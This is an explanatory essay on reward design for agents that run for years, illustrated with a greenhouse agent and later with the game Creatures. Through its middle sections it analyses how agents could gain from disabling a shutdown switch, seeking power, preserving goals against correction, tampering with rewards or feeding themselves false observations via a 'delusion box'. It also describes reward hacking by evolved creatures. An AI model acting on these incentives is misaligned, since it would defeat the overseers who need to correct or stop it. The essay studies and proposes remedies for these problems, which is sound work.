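The recurring reward is the best at keeping a long-running agent at work, but it also gives the agent the most to lose from a shutdown. Suppose the operator plans to switch the agent off in 100 steps, and the agent could prevent this by using the next 50 steps to disable the switch, earning nothing meanwhile. It will earn about 95 if it keeps working and about 951 if it disables the switch. An agent that maximises average reward also does better by disabling the switch, because any finite effort leaves its long-run average at 1, while a shutdown lowers it to 0.

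Staying on is a subgoal that helps the agent earn its top-level reward, so the incentive to stay on doesn't require a fear of death or a separate reward for survival, the possibility Fridman raised with Carmack. The agent will act on that incentive only if it can influence the switch and has learned, or can work out, that the switch affects its rewards.

An agent that has finished a one-off task loses nothing by being shut down, so it has no reason either to block the switch or to leave it alone. Before it finishes, it has a reason to stay on. With a recurring reward, a lower discount factor reduces the loss from a shutdown, to only 10 at a γ of 0.9, but doesn't remove it. The lower discount factor would also stop the greenhouse agent from planning a season ahead.

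### Turner's theorems on power and shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open. They worked with finite environments where the agent can observe the full state, and they represented shutdown as a state the agent can't leave.

They define "most" by shuffling rewards among states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for any assignment of rewards to states, it is true in at least as many shuffles of those rewards as its opposite is. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in the off state or in any of three other states, and the four have different rewards. An agent that maximises average reward will go to the one with the highest reward. The off state has the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles, so the agent should avoid it in the other three quarters.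 Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where a player that survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as the best return an agent could achieve from it, averaged across many possible reward functions, after adjusting for the discount and leaving out the current state's reward. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose which of two other states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. In one of the paper's small environments, it is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

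The theorems concern optimal policies, but Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real tasks are often only partly observable. They also acknowledge that designers don't pick rewards at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes this last point further, arguing that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how an agent with particular values will behave. It also objects that feasible technical fixes could remove the threat. Finally, it argues that claiming an agent will avoid shutdown is much weaker than claiming it will pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe.

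Later work tried to bring the results closer to trained systems. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two further results. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli found that a broad class of decision-makers tends to seek power if their objectives can be retargeted across a family of goals. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent whose learned goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Yet Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open empirical question whether frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

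If a designer already knows the reward, calculating directly how much of it a shutdown would forfeit is more useful than counting shuffled rewards. The theorems matter more when nobody knows the reward in advance, for example because a search or the agent itself might produce it. In that case, they give some reason to expect that the agent will have an incentive to stay on unless someone designs against it.

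### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed such a design. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes it, an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. It can prefer a profitable 100-hour run to an unprofitable 100-hour run, but it has no preference between any 100-hour run and any 200-hour run.

Thornley's condition differs from ordinary indifference. An agent that is indifferent between running for 100 hours and 200 hours will choose 200 if the longer run comes with one extra euro, so it would resist a shutdown whenever resistance brought some small benefit. Under Thornley's condition, the agent has no preference between the two lengths, with or without the extra euro.

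In 2026, Cullen and colleagues tried to train agents to have this property. In their small grid worlds, an agent could press a button that delayed the end of the game. The reward shrank when the agent kept producing runs of the same length, which encouraged it to vary the length. They scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when all available lengths are equally likely, and on usefulness, which measures how well the agent performs given the length of the run. The trained agents came close to the maximum score on both.

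That is encouraging evidence that a reward can produce the pattern, but the grid worlds offer only a few possible lengths and a clearly marked button. A greenhouse agent would face thousands of actions that each slightly affect how long it runs. The condition could also remove motives that the operator wants the agent to have. An agent with no preference about run length has no reason to repair a fault merely because the fault would stop it next month. It might also still resist other interventions. If the grower wants to replace its reward while leaving it switched on, the run lasts equally long whether or not the replacement succeeds, so the agent can prefer the history in which the grower fails.

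### What a single number can express

Thornley's condition also conflicts with ordinary rewards because it requires some histories to be incomparable. An ordinary reward function gives every history a number, and any two numbers can be compared, so it cannot represent the condition in full. Cullen and colleagues work around this by making the reward depend on the lengths of the agent's earlier runs.

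Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for other tasks that an ordinary reward can't express. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state, the action and the next state. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories, and proved that each type includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

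One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going left is acceptable, and so is always going up, but switching between them isn't. Another example has two states and two actions, and the rule is that the agent must use each action in exactly one state. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state. The agent could therefore break the rule by using the same action in both states and still score the maximum.

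The researchers also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the exceptions occur outside contrived puzzles too, although the proportions may differ in larger environments.

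Memory can remove some of the exceptions. If the state includes the agent's last move, for example, the agent can be rewarded for repeating it. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that takes a finite environment and a task and either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But they proved that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This is a difficulty for an agent meant to run for years, because its environment may change in ways the designer didn't foresee.

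The five axioms in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues state exactly what preferences have to be like for a Markov reward to exist. Four come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. Being equally happy with either is allowed, but having no view isn't.
- Transitivity: if tomatoes are at least as good as peppers, and peppers as good as cucumbers, then tomatoes are at least as good as cucumbers.
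- Independence: a preference between two outcomes stays the same when each is mixed with an equal chance of some third outcome.
- Continuity: for a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

These four axioms are enough to guarantee a reward, but it may depend on the agent's whole history. After ten years, computing it could require a record of everything that had happened. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, rules out this dependence. It requires that putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which can depend only on that step. If the factor is always 1, it makes no difference which of two equally likely futures comes a step later.

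A preference for steady income can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If it dislikes variation in the total enough, it should choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. The best choice depends on the first amount, so a Markov reward can't produce it unless the state records that amount. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies such risk-sensitive tasks, tasks that balance several objectives, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows a related result for environments with finitely many possible histories. If no scoring of whole histories can reproduce a ranking of gambles over them, the ranking must violate at least one of the four von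 Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Under the theorem, a grower whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a matching reward and discount, even if the grower can't state them. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs both from the preferences, so in principle the grower only has to compare outcomes. The theorem doesn't show that a real person's preferences over years of operation satisfy the axioms, or that anyone could collect enough comparisons.

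### Goals that expire and come back

Li (2020), in *Some Insights into Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Systems*, accepts that a single sum of rewards might express every goal but doubts that a lifelong learner should use one. If the objective is the total reward over a fixed lifespan, the agent learns how well it did only when it dies. The best action can also depend on how much time is left, so each observation has to include the agent's age, which means no observation ever repeats. The agent learns its lessons too late to use them itself, though they can help the next agent.

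Li's alternative is to give the agent local goals that expire and recur. The reward consists of an indicator of which goal is active and a number that the agent receives only when that goal expires, either because the agent has achieved it or because time has run out. Another goal then begins. Hunger works similarly, since a person who has eaten moves on to something else and is hungry again a few hours later. These goals differ from the subgoals in the greenhouse example because the agent has no higher reward that they must contribute to.

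Li tested the idea on an agent that fetches food and carries it home on an 11-by-11 grid. It lives for 100 million steps and has 24 steps to complete each errand. It earns 1 for arriving and −1 for running out of time. For each goal, the agent keeps a pool of policies that scored well, and it tries copies, mutations and new policies. Four actions in 74 positions give 4⁷⁴ possible policies, so random search would rarely find a good one. Li therefore often replaced the penalty for failure with a small reward for distance travelled. With this change, the agent's success rate at finding the food reached 100 per cent after about 25 million steps, or about 8 million if its new policies tended to take the same action in similar positions.

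In a harder version, the reward steered the agent towards the longer of two tunnels but was slightly higher for using the shorter one. With the same bias in its policies, the agent found the food reliably after 50 million steps and had switched to the shorter tunnel by 90 million. Without the bias, it didn't become fully reliable in its lifetime. These results are averages over 20 runs of a very simple task, and the agent learned slowly, but it did all of its learning within one lifetime.

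Li's argument against the single sum is weaker than the demonstration because it depends on a fixed lifespan. If the task has no set end and the agent maximises a discounted or average reward, the best action in a familiar situation doesn't have to depend on the agent's age, so experience can repeat. The queue and pendulum agents in *Reward Centering* learned during uninterrupted runs with an ordinary numerical reward. Local goals are therefore only one way to make learning possible within a life.

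They do have another advantage that Li doesn't discuss. The agent scores each policy only on the current errand, so a shutdown forfeits at most the reward for that errand, compared with 1,000 for an agent that earns 1 per step at a γ of 0.999. The short horizon also has a drawback, which doesn't arise in Li's grid because the food source never runs out, so the way the agent completes today's errand can't harm tomorrow's. In a greenhouse, a fresh goal for each harvest would give the agent no reason to protect the soil, which is also the problem with the seasonal score. Someone would have to add a goal for looking after the soil and decide when it should take precedence over the harvest.

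## Whether an agent can choose its own top-level reward

A grower who leaves an agent alone for years might want it to decide when the soil matters more than the harvest, and even to replace its top-level reward if it finds a better one. But the agent needs some standard for judging which reward is better.

### The regress argument

Suppose the greenhouse agent has a reward for profit and could exchange it for a reward for leaf area. The argument that it can't choose freely between them goes as follows:

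1. To have a reason for choosing one reward over the other, the agent must rank them.
2. Ranking them takes a standard, such as "whichever leads to more profit" or "whichever is easier to earn".
3. The standard determines which reward the agent ends up with, so the standard is the agent's real top-level criterion.
4. If the agent can choose the standard too, it needs another standard for that choice, and the same reasoning applies again.

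If the series never ends, the agent never gets to choose. If it does end, it may end at a standard the agent didn't choose. The agent could also pick a reward at random, but it would have no reason to think the new reward was better than the old one. The only other possibility is that the agent judges each reward by that same reward, which is circular.

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues makes the third step more precise. If the agent's ranking of the futures that the two rewards would lead to satisfies the theorem's five axioms, then the agent already had a reward that matches this ranking before it considered any replacement.

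The choice of judge makes a large difference. In the table, rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, and the agent can predict how it would behave after adopting each reward. The figures are illustrative.

| Reward the agent could adopt | Average score by that same reward | Average score by the present reward, profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leaf area | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A constant 1, whatever happens | 1 | 0.1 |

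If an agent scores each candidate reward by that reward's own standard, a constant reward that always gives the maximum wins. Adding more candidates wouldn't help, because none can score above the maximum. Once the agent adopts the constant reward, every action earns the same, so an agent meant to water plants has no reason to do so.

If the agent rates possible goals by profit, it keeps profit as its goal, because pursuing profit usually makes more of it than pursuing something else. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would protect their goals for this reason. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved a version of the claim for an agent with a utility function, a formula that scores its history. If the agent rates changes by its present formula and makes only those that bring a strict gain, it never changes the formula. Hibbard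 quotes a similar conclusion from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed a theoretical program called the Gödel machine. The program can rewrite any of its own code, including its goal, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present goal.

An agent that judges by its present reward can still have reasons to change it. If it learns imperfectly, it might make more profit by learning from a reward that also rewards experiments. If the grower can read its program, it might gain the use of a second greenhouse by adopting a reward for crop health. And if its top-level reward is for following whatever hourly reward the grower currently approves, it will change the hourly reward as often as the grower does. In all these cases the agent judges the change to be good by the standard it already had, so it hasn't chosen its top-level criterion.

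### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this reasoning into theorems. In one of their models, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and the agent adds them up, discounting later ones. An ordinary reward is the special case in which the utility is the latest reward. The agent can change itself in any way at any time, which is more power than a real system would have.

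The researchers compared three ways for such an agent to value the future. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The program can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command that sets its utility to 1 at every step, because that gives the highest possible total. In the worst case, its only goal would then be to survive so that it keeps receiving the false score. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

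An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but ignores that modifying itself will change its later actions. It gives the same value to two plans that differ only in whether it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to the modification and could ruin itself by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its modified self would do. It sees that a program with a constant score would have no reason to win at chess, so it doesn't type the command. It can still make other changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever changes a realistic agent makes, its later actions remain as good as those of its original policy, judged by the original utility function. Hibbard had shown only that at least one best policy leaves the agent unmodified, while this theorem covers every best policy,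 including those that make changes with no benefit.

The theorem assumes that the original utility function captures what people want. If it doesn't, the realistic agent's tendency to preserve that function causes problems, and Everitt and colleagues list three. The agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If the function is supposed to improve as the agent learns about people's values, the agent will have an incentive to stop that learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects. In a greenhouse, a designer who forgot to penalize water use in the first year might be unable to add the penalty in the third.

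### The delusion box

Even an agent that never changes its reward function can feed that function false information. The 2016 theorem doesn't rule out the chess program altering the chessboard software to report false victories.

Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use it.

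The first is a reinforcement learner, which receives its reward as part of its observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r). For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

The second agent seeks a goal, which it recognises from a particular sequence of observations. Its utility halves with each step of delay. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and the box can display those observations in three, the false success has 128 times the utility, so this agent uses the box too.

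The third agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly. It keeps making wrong predictions about the real world, so it programs the box to show an endless, simple pattern.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge, which means ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. A sequence it has programmed itself rules out almost none of them, so the agent has a reason to keep looking at the real world. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four that won't use the box constantly.

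The box also affects how much of their surroundings the agents can still observe. The reinforcement learner can falsify its reward without changing its other observations, so in a greenhouse it could overwrite the profit figure and still read the thermometers. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations. A prediction seeker running the greenhouse could feed itself a constant reading of 20°C while the crop froze.

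Ring and Orseau describe most of their results as arguments, not proofs, and no computer could run the idealised agents exactly. The knowledge seeker also avoids only one kind of failure. It seeks accurate observations, but growing tomatoes is not one of its goals. If it could learn more from dying plants than from healthy ones, it would have a reason to let them die.

Hibbard's answer is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. A greenhouse agent like this would score the fruit it believes is on the plants. Taping a photograph of ripe tomatoes over the camera wouldn't raise the score, because the agent would know it had taped the photograph there. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model, but he argues that a bad model causes simpler disasters than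 wireheading anyway, just as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer can lead someone to shoot himself.

### Designs that remove the reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, looked for designs under which an agent gains nothing by changing its reward function or falsifying the information that goes into it. They illustrated changes to the reward function with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1.

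| Design | What the agent tries to maximise | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | The rewards it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward, expecting changes | Future reward by its present function, allowing for changes in its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | Future reward by its present function, as if that function would always control its actions | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and collects diamonds |
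| Direct learning | The reward the user intends, which it has to infer | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second and third designs closely resemble the realistic and ignorant agents of 2016, but the ignorant agent now looks more attractive. Because it overlooks the effects of changing its reward, it might damage itself by accident, but it also doesn't resist correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the reward from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. They add that Q-learning may naturally behave like the ignorant agent.

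Assistance games are a form of direct learning in which the agent and a person share the same objective, but only the person knows what it is. The agent learns about the objective from the person's behaviour. It has an incentive to make that behaviour as informative as possible, so it has no reason to corrupt the evidence. It might still go too far to get information, for instance by forcefully interrogating the person. The designer also has to specify how the person's behaviour relates to their wishes. If that specification is wrong, the agent can dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

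With the counterfactual design, the designer doesn't have to specify this relationship, but the agent can ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns what the user wants and also ignores the effects of any change to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch it off without resistance.

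Falsified information needs different remedies. One is to let the reward depend on the agent's whole record of actions and observations, so that an agent that covers its camera can lose its reward from then on. Such a reward exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the designer could reward the agent for following that policy. But a designer who knew the policy wouldn't need a learning agent. The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to reward the agent according to its beliefs. The reward program then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, even after further training changes how the agent represents them.

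These results concern incentives, and they depend on assumptions that a real greenhouse might violate. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the grower can read the function and responds to it, the agent may have a reason to change it. Everitt and colleagues leave implementing the designs as practical algorithms and testing them to later work. They propose ways to stop an agent from corrupting a reward, but don't claim to have found a good one.

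### Inferring the reward from people

The regress argument shows that an agent needs some criterion before it can choose its reward, but not that a person has to write that criterion as a formula. People's first criteria came from evolution, and the user in an assistance game never has to state the objective.

A designer can also write a formula and tell the agent not to take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't mention it. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava if it encounters any.

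The alternative robot considers what Alice might have meant. It assumes that the probability of her writing a particular reward is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the true value to her of the behaviour that the reward would produce on the training maps, and β measures her skill as a designer. If β is 1, she is about 20 times as likely to write a reward that produces behaviour worth 3 points more. If β is 0, she chooses at random, so the robot learns nothing from the reward she wrote.

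The robot then reasons backwards from the written reward to the possible true ones. A reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so Alice's formula gives no evidence about which she meant. Suppose the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 100-point penalty, and the shortcut across it saves 4 points. Crossing would lose 46 points on average, so the robot should go round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot even more cautious by having it avoid risks when it is uncertain about the reward.

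Exact inference is usually impractical because the robot would have to work out the consequences of every reward Alice might have written. One shortcut is to find the behaviour that her reward produces on the training map and treat it as a demonstration by her. The robot counts it as more demonstrations if it assumes she is more skilled.

In small simulated maps, this approach did much better than taking the reward literally. The robot could avoid lava even when the designer had built no lava detector. In another test, one sensor identified some squares as grass and another identified them as the target. A robot that took the reward literally could go to these squares and collect reward, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

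The method still needs a person to specify the possible true rewards, how likely each is at the outset, the training environment and how skilled the designer is assumed to be. If none of the possible rewards penalises lava, the robot can't infer that Alice would have wanted it to avoid lava.

### Rewards that users can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose another way to avoid a fixed formula. They want agents to learn over months or years from a continuous stream of experience. They object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its results, because an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues.

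"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues for grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. Examples include exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit and heart rate. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it tasted good. An expert's judgment of the recipe in advance isn't grounded, because it doesn't measure the result.

A single grounded signal might be enough to produce broad abilities, but it wouldn't let users direct the agent towards different goals. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts, and if the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The network is then adjusted according to the user's satisfaction.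 The agent maximises grounded signals from moment to moment, while the system as a whole is optimised for good feedback from the user.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" says in a footnote that the user's feedback can be seen as a single reward function for the agent's overall objective. The agent maximises it by constructing another reward from grounded signals. So the agent makes a reward for itself, but the user still provides the standard for judging that reward.

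The agent has much more freedom with subgoals. Silver and Sutton want to revive "options", a method that Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described in 1999 for breaking long tasks into parts. An option is a way of behaving that includes a rule for when to stop, such as drying the greenhouse air until humidity falls below 75 per cent. The agent can invent any number of these subproblems without causing a regress, because it uses the top-level reward to choose among them.

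Silver and Sutton also see adjustable rewards as a safety measure. If an agent pursued paperclip production too far, people's concern could lead to a change in its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They concede that this offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The analysis of reward tampering suggests two problems. An agent that plans by its present reward and expects that reward to be changed may try to prevent this. An agent that aims at user satisfaction may find it easier to influence what users report than to serve them well. For example, a fitness agent could set easy targets and praise the user for meeting them.

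*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, objects that the proposal doesn't specify which observations should become rewards, which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how later evidence should change earlier conclusions. Silver and Sutton call their scheme a sketch, so these are gaps more than mistakes. But the missing details determine what the agent is for. For example, if a user's step count rises while sleep gets worse, the network has to determine whether fitness has improved.

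Silver has since founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge through its own experience. Huang and Lin announced in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the venture capital firm Sequoia had invested in the company. The announcement is an investor's statement of ambition and does not provide evidence that user-adjusted rewards work.

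### People who take up new ends

Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argues that autonomous agents require a "move away from externally specified goals". Ott distinguishes low-level rewards, such as the taste of food, from high-level rewards that people construct. A football goal, for example, can delight a whole country, although nothing in human anatomy makes a ball crossing a line pleasurable. Ott thinks agents should be able to assign rewards themselves in a similar way. If the designer fixes the value of every stimulus in advance, the agent may learn only how to obtain the reward, without understanding cause and effect.

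The football example shows that an agent could acquire rewards its designer never listed. But Ott traces biological reward to a nervous system that processes the stimulus and to dopamine signals that shape later learning. A football fan's brain had ways of acquiring new rewards before the fan had heard of football. An artificial agent would also need such a process, which a designer could supply without mentioning football or any other goal. An agent that assigned rewards without any prior process would have no reason to value a healthy crop more than a dead one.

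A comment on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a response to Silver and Sutton, raises the harder case of a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death to protect a secret. Revealing it would end the pain, so he doesn't seem to be maximising reward in any simple sense. The commenter suggests that part of human motivation evolved to work like a utility function over states of the world. In this view, people learn the function's content partly through social rewards and partly through reasoning, and it sometimes becomes resistant to further change.

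If this conjecture about human psychology is right, a person need not later judge an end by the reward that helped create it. The revolutionary may judge every new proposal by his loyalty to the cause, even though his comrades' earlier approval helped form that loyalty. This is consistent with the regress argument, which rules out choosing a first criterion for a reason but not acquiring one through experience.

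People may also lack a complete ranking of their ends. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider incomparable. Someone choosing between a career in the courts and one in a charity might have no standard for deciding, and might come to care more about whichever value the work serves. An agent could acquire a new top-level criterion in the same way, and its designer would have little basis for predicting which one.

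### Turner's objection

The regress argument and the delusion box both assume that the agent pursues its reward. Alex Turner challenges that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimizers. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A greenhouse agent would fit the definition if it preferred a false profit figure to a real harvest that went unrecorded.

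His argument starts from the role of reward in training, which is to make the actions that led to it more likely. Suppose a greenhouse policy earned its rewards by growing fruit and never touched the accounting program. Training would have strengthened whatever led it to grow fruit, but not tampering with the accounts. The trained policy could later learn that it can edit the accounts and still not do so, because its goal is to grow fruit. Training could equally have given it the goal of keeping carbon dioxide high, like the earlier policy that pumped gas through a leaking roof.

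If Turner is right, writing down a reward doesn't determine the trained agent's top-level criterion. His argument also weakens the prediction that a reinforcement learner will use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's agent calculates the reward it would get from each action, but a trained neural network might never do this.

Turner's claim has limits. In a 2023 note, he says the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment to plan. An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the ones with the highest predicted reward is pursuing reward by design. If a policy tampers with its reward by chance during training, the extra reward will also make it more likely to tamper again.

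Reward hacking by current systems is ambiguous evidence that they pursue reward, although some critics argue that it shows they do. A policy might repeat a trick that worked in training without aiming for reward. Turner's definition suggests a better test, in which researchers could put the system in an unfamiliar situation where doing the task and getting the reward require different actions, and see which it chooses.

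The case is different again for an agent that never stops learning. *Two Notions of a Goal*, an essay that separates the states an agent aims at from the measure of its success, points out that a system with a training cut-off learns its aims first and acts on them after deployment, while continual learners, including people, do both at once. If a greenhouse agent kept learning after it had come to care about fruit, its aims could change whenever the grower changed the reward. If it foresaw this, it would have the realistic agent's reason to protect its present goal, even though nobody wrote that goal down.

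## Games and animated creatures with built-in drives

Animals learn throughout their lives, and hunger gives them a reason to act every day. In the 1990s, several computer-graphics researchers gave simulated animals motives such as hunger and fear. A British games company also let its simulated animals learn from such motives, in the game *Creatures*. The game used drives, which are internal variables such as hunger. An animal receives punishment when a drive rises and reward when it falls. Drives look well suited to agents that run for years, because eating today doesn't use up the reward for eating tomorrow.

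### Fishes, a dog and evolved swimmers

In *Artificial Fishes* (1994), Tu and Terzopoulos describe fish that animate themselves. The animator sets each fish's habits, such as its sex and whether it likes darkness, and a program called the intention generator combines those habits with what the fish senses. According to *Animated Artificial Fishes*, the generator tracks three internal variables (hunger, libido and fear) and picks one of eight behaviours, including eating, mating, escaping and schooling. It checks for anything frightening first.

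Hunger in these simulated fish helps select a hunting routine that the programmers wrote. It isn't a reward, because a successful hunt doesn't change the routine. Some of the fish could also learn to swim through practice, and *Artificial Animals (and Humans)* (Terzopoulos, 2000) lists a learning centre among the parts of such an animal's brain. This practice changes how well a fish moves but not the motives its designers gave it.

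Bruce Blumberg's virtual dog lived in a three-dimensional world with other simulated animals and a human user. Its control mechanism was based on ethology, the study of animal behaviour, so here too a designer decided how motives should lead to actions. The Synthetic Characters group at the MIT Media Lab extended this approach. In *Using an Ethologically-Inspired Model to Learn Apparent Temporal Causality for Planning in Synthetic Creatures*, the group set out to rebuild how its creatures learn and choose actions, paying closer attention to theories of animal learning.

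Karl Sims used simulated evolution to shape both the bodies and the control circuits of the creatures shown in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. He typically started with 300 random creatures, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with mutated and recombined copies of those. After 50 to 100 rounds, some creatures swam like water snakes, while others paddled or hopped. But Sims chose the goals himself, scoring creatures on swimming, walking, jumping, following a light or winning control of a green cube.

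He also had to keep correcting these measures. For swimming, he scored the greatest distance from the starting point, so circling earned little, and he gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so a single push at the start wasn't enough. On land, a creature could reach a high speed just by falling over, so he let each one collapse before its test began. His outtakes show what he calls "unexpected methods of cheating", the evolutionary counterpart of reward hacking.

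Each test lasted perhaps ten simulated seconds. The score determined which creatures had offspring, but no creature received it as a reward or learned from it. A creature evolved to swim would therefore keep paddling after paddling became useless, unless Sims evolved it again.

### Reward as a chemical

Steve Grand, who designed the 1996 game *Creatures*, asked Dave Cliff, an artificial-life researcher at the University of Sussex, to evaluate it. Times Higher Education reports that Cliff was so impressed that he joined the project as a consultant. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra therefore had a stake in the product when they wrote their technical description, *Creatures* (1996), before the launch. They reported no measurements, remarking that "sales figures will be our results". The game sold 600,000 copies, which is good evidence that people enjoyed it but very little evidence of how well the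 animals learned.

In *Creatures*, the player looks after small furry animals called norns. Grand and colleagues describe a distinction drawn by the company Maxis between a game, which ends with a score, and a "software toy", which has neither a score nor an end to aim for. *Creatures* is a software toy in this sense. A norn does die, since genes for ageing may switch on if it survives long enough, but it learns throughout its life and nobody resets it between tasks.

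Alan Zucconi, who made a short documentary about the game, lists 13 drives in the original norns: pain, need for pleasure, hunger, coldness, hotness, tiredness, sleepiness, loneliness, overcrowdedness, fear, boredom, anger and sex drive. The program represents each one as a simulated chemical in the norn's body, and a higher concentration means a more pressing drive. Events don't produce reward directly. They release other chemicals that raise or reduce a drive, and two kinds of reaction do the rest:

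DriveRaiser → Drive + Punishment

DriveReducer + Drive → Reward

The second reaction happens only if some of the drive is present. Food releases a hunger reducer that turns hunger into reward, so a full norn, which has no hunger to convert, gets no reward. One object can also affect several drives. A shower might relieve heat, cold and tiredness but make the norn sleepier, so whether it is worth taking depends on the norn's condition at the time.

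The player is a separate source of reward. Stroking a norn with the on-screen hand generates a reward signal and slapping it generates a punishment signal, so the player acts as the trainer Carmack imagined. Norns don't always respond to these signals. One player charted the chemistry of a norn that kept hitting its neighbours and concluded that it responded well to reward from the hand but not to punishment.

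### A hungry norn learns to eat

A norn's brain has about 1,000 simulated neurons and 5,000 connections. Suppose a young norn is hungry and a piece of cheese is beside it. One group of cells directs the norn's attention to the cheese because nothing else nearby is moving or making a noise. Other cells register that the norn is hungry and that food is present and close.

These signals go to a region of 640 cells, each of which responds to a combination of one to four inputs. One cell has come to represent "hungry, food, near me", and it fires only when all three inputs are active. It sends its signal to some of the 16 decision cells, each of which stands for one possible action, though Zucconi's table shows that the original game left four of them unused. The norn performs the action whose cell is strongest. In this case the action is "push", which is how a norn eats food.

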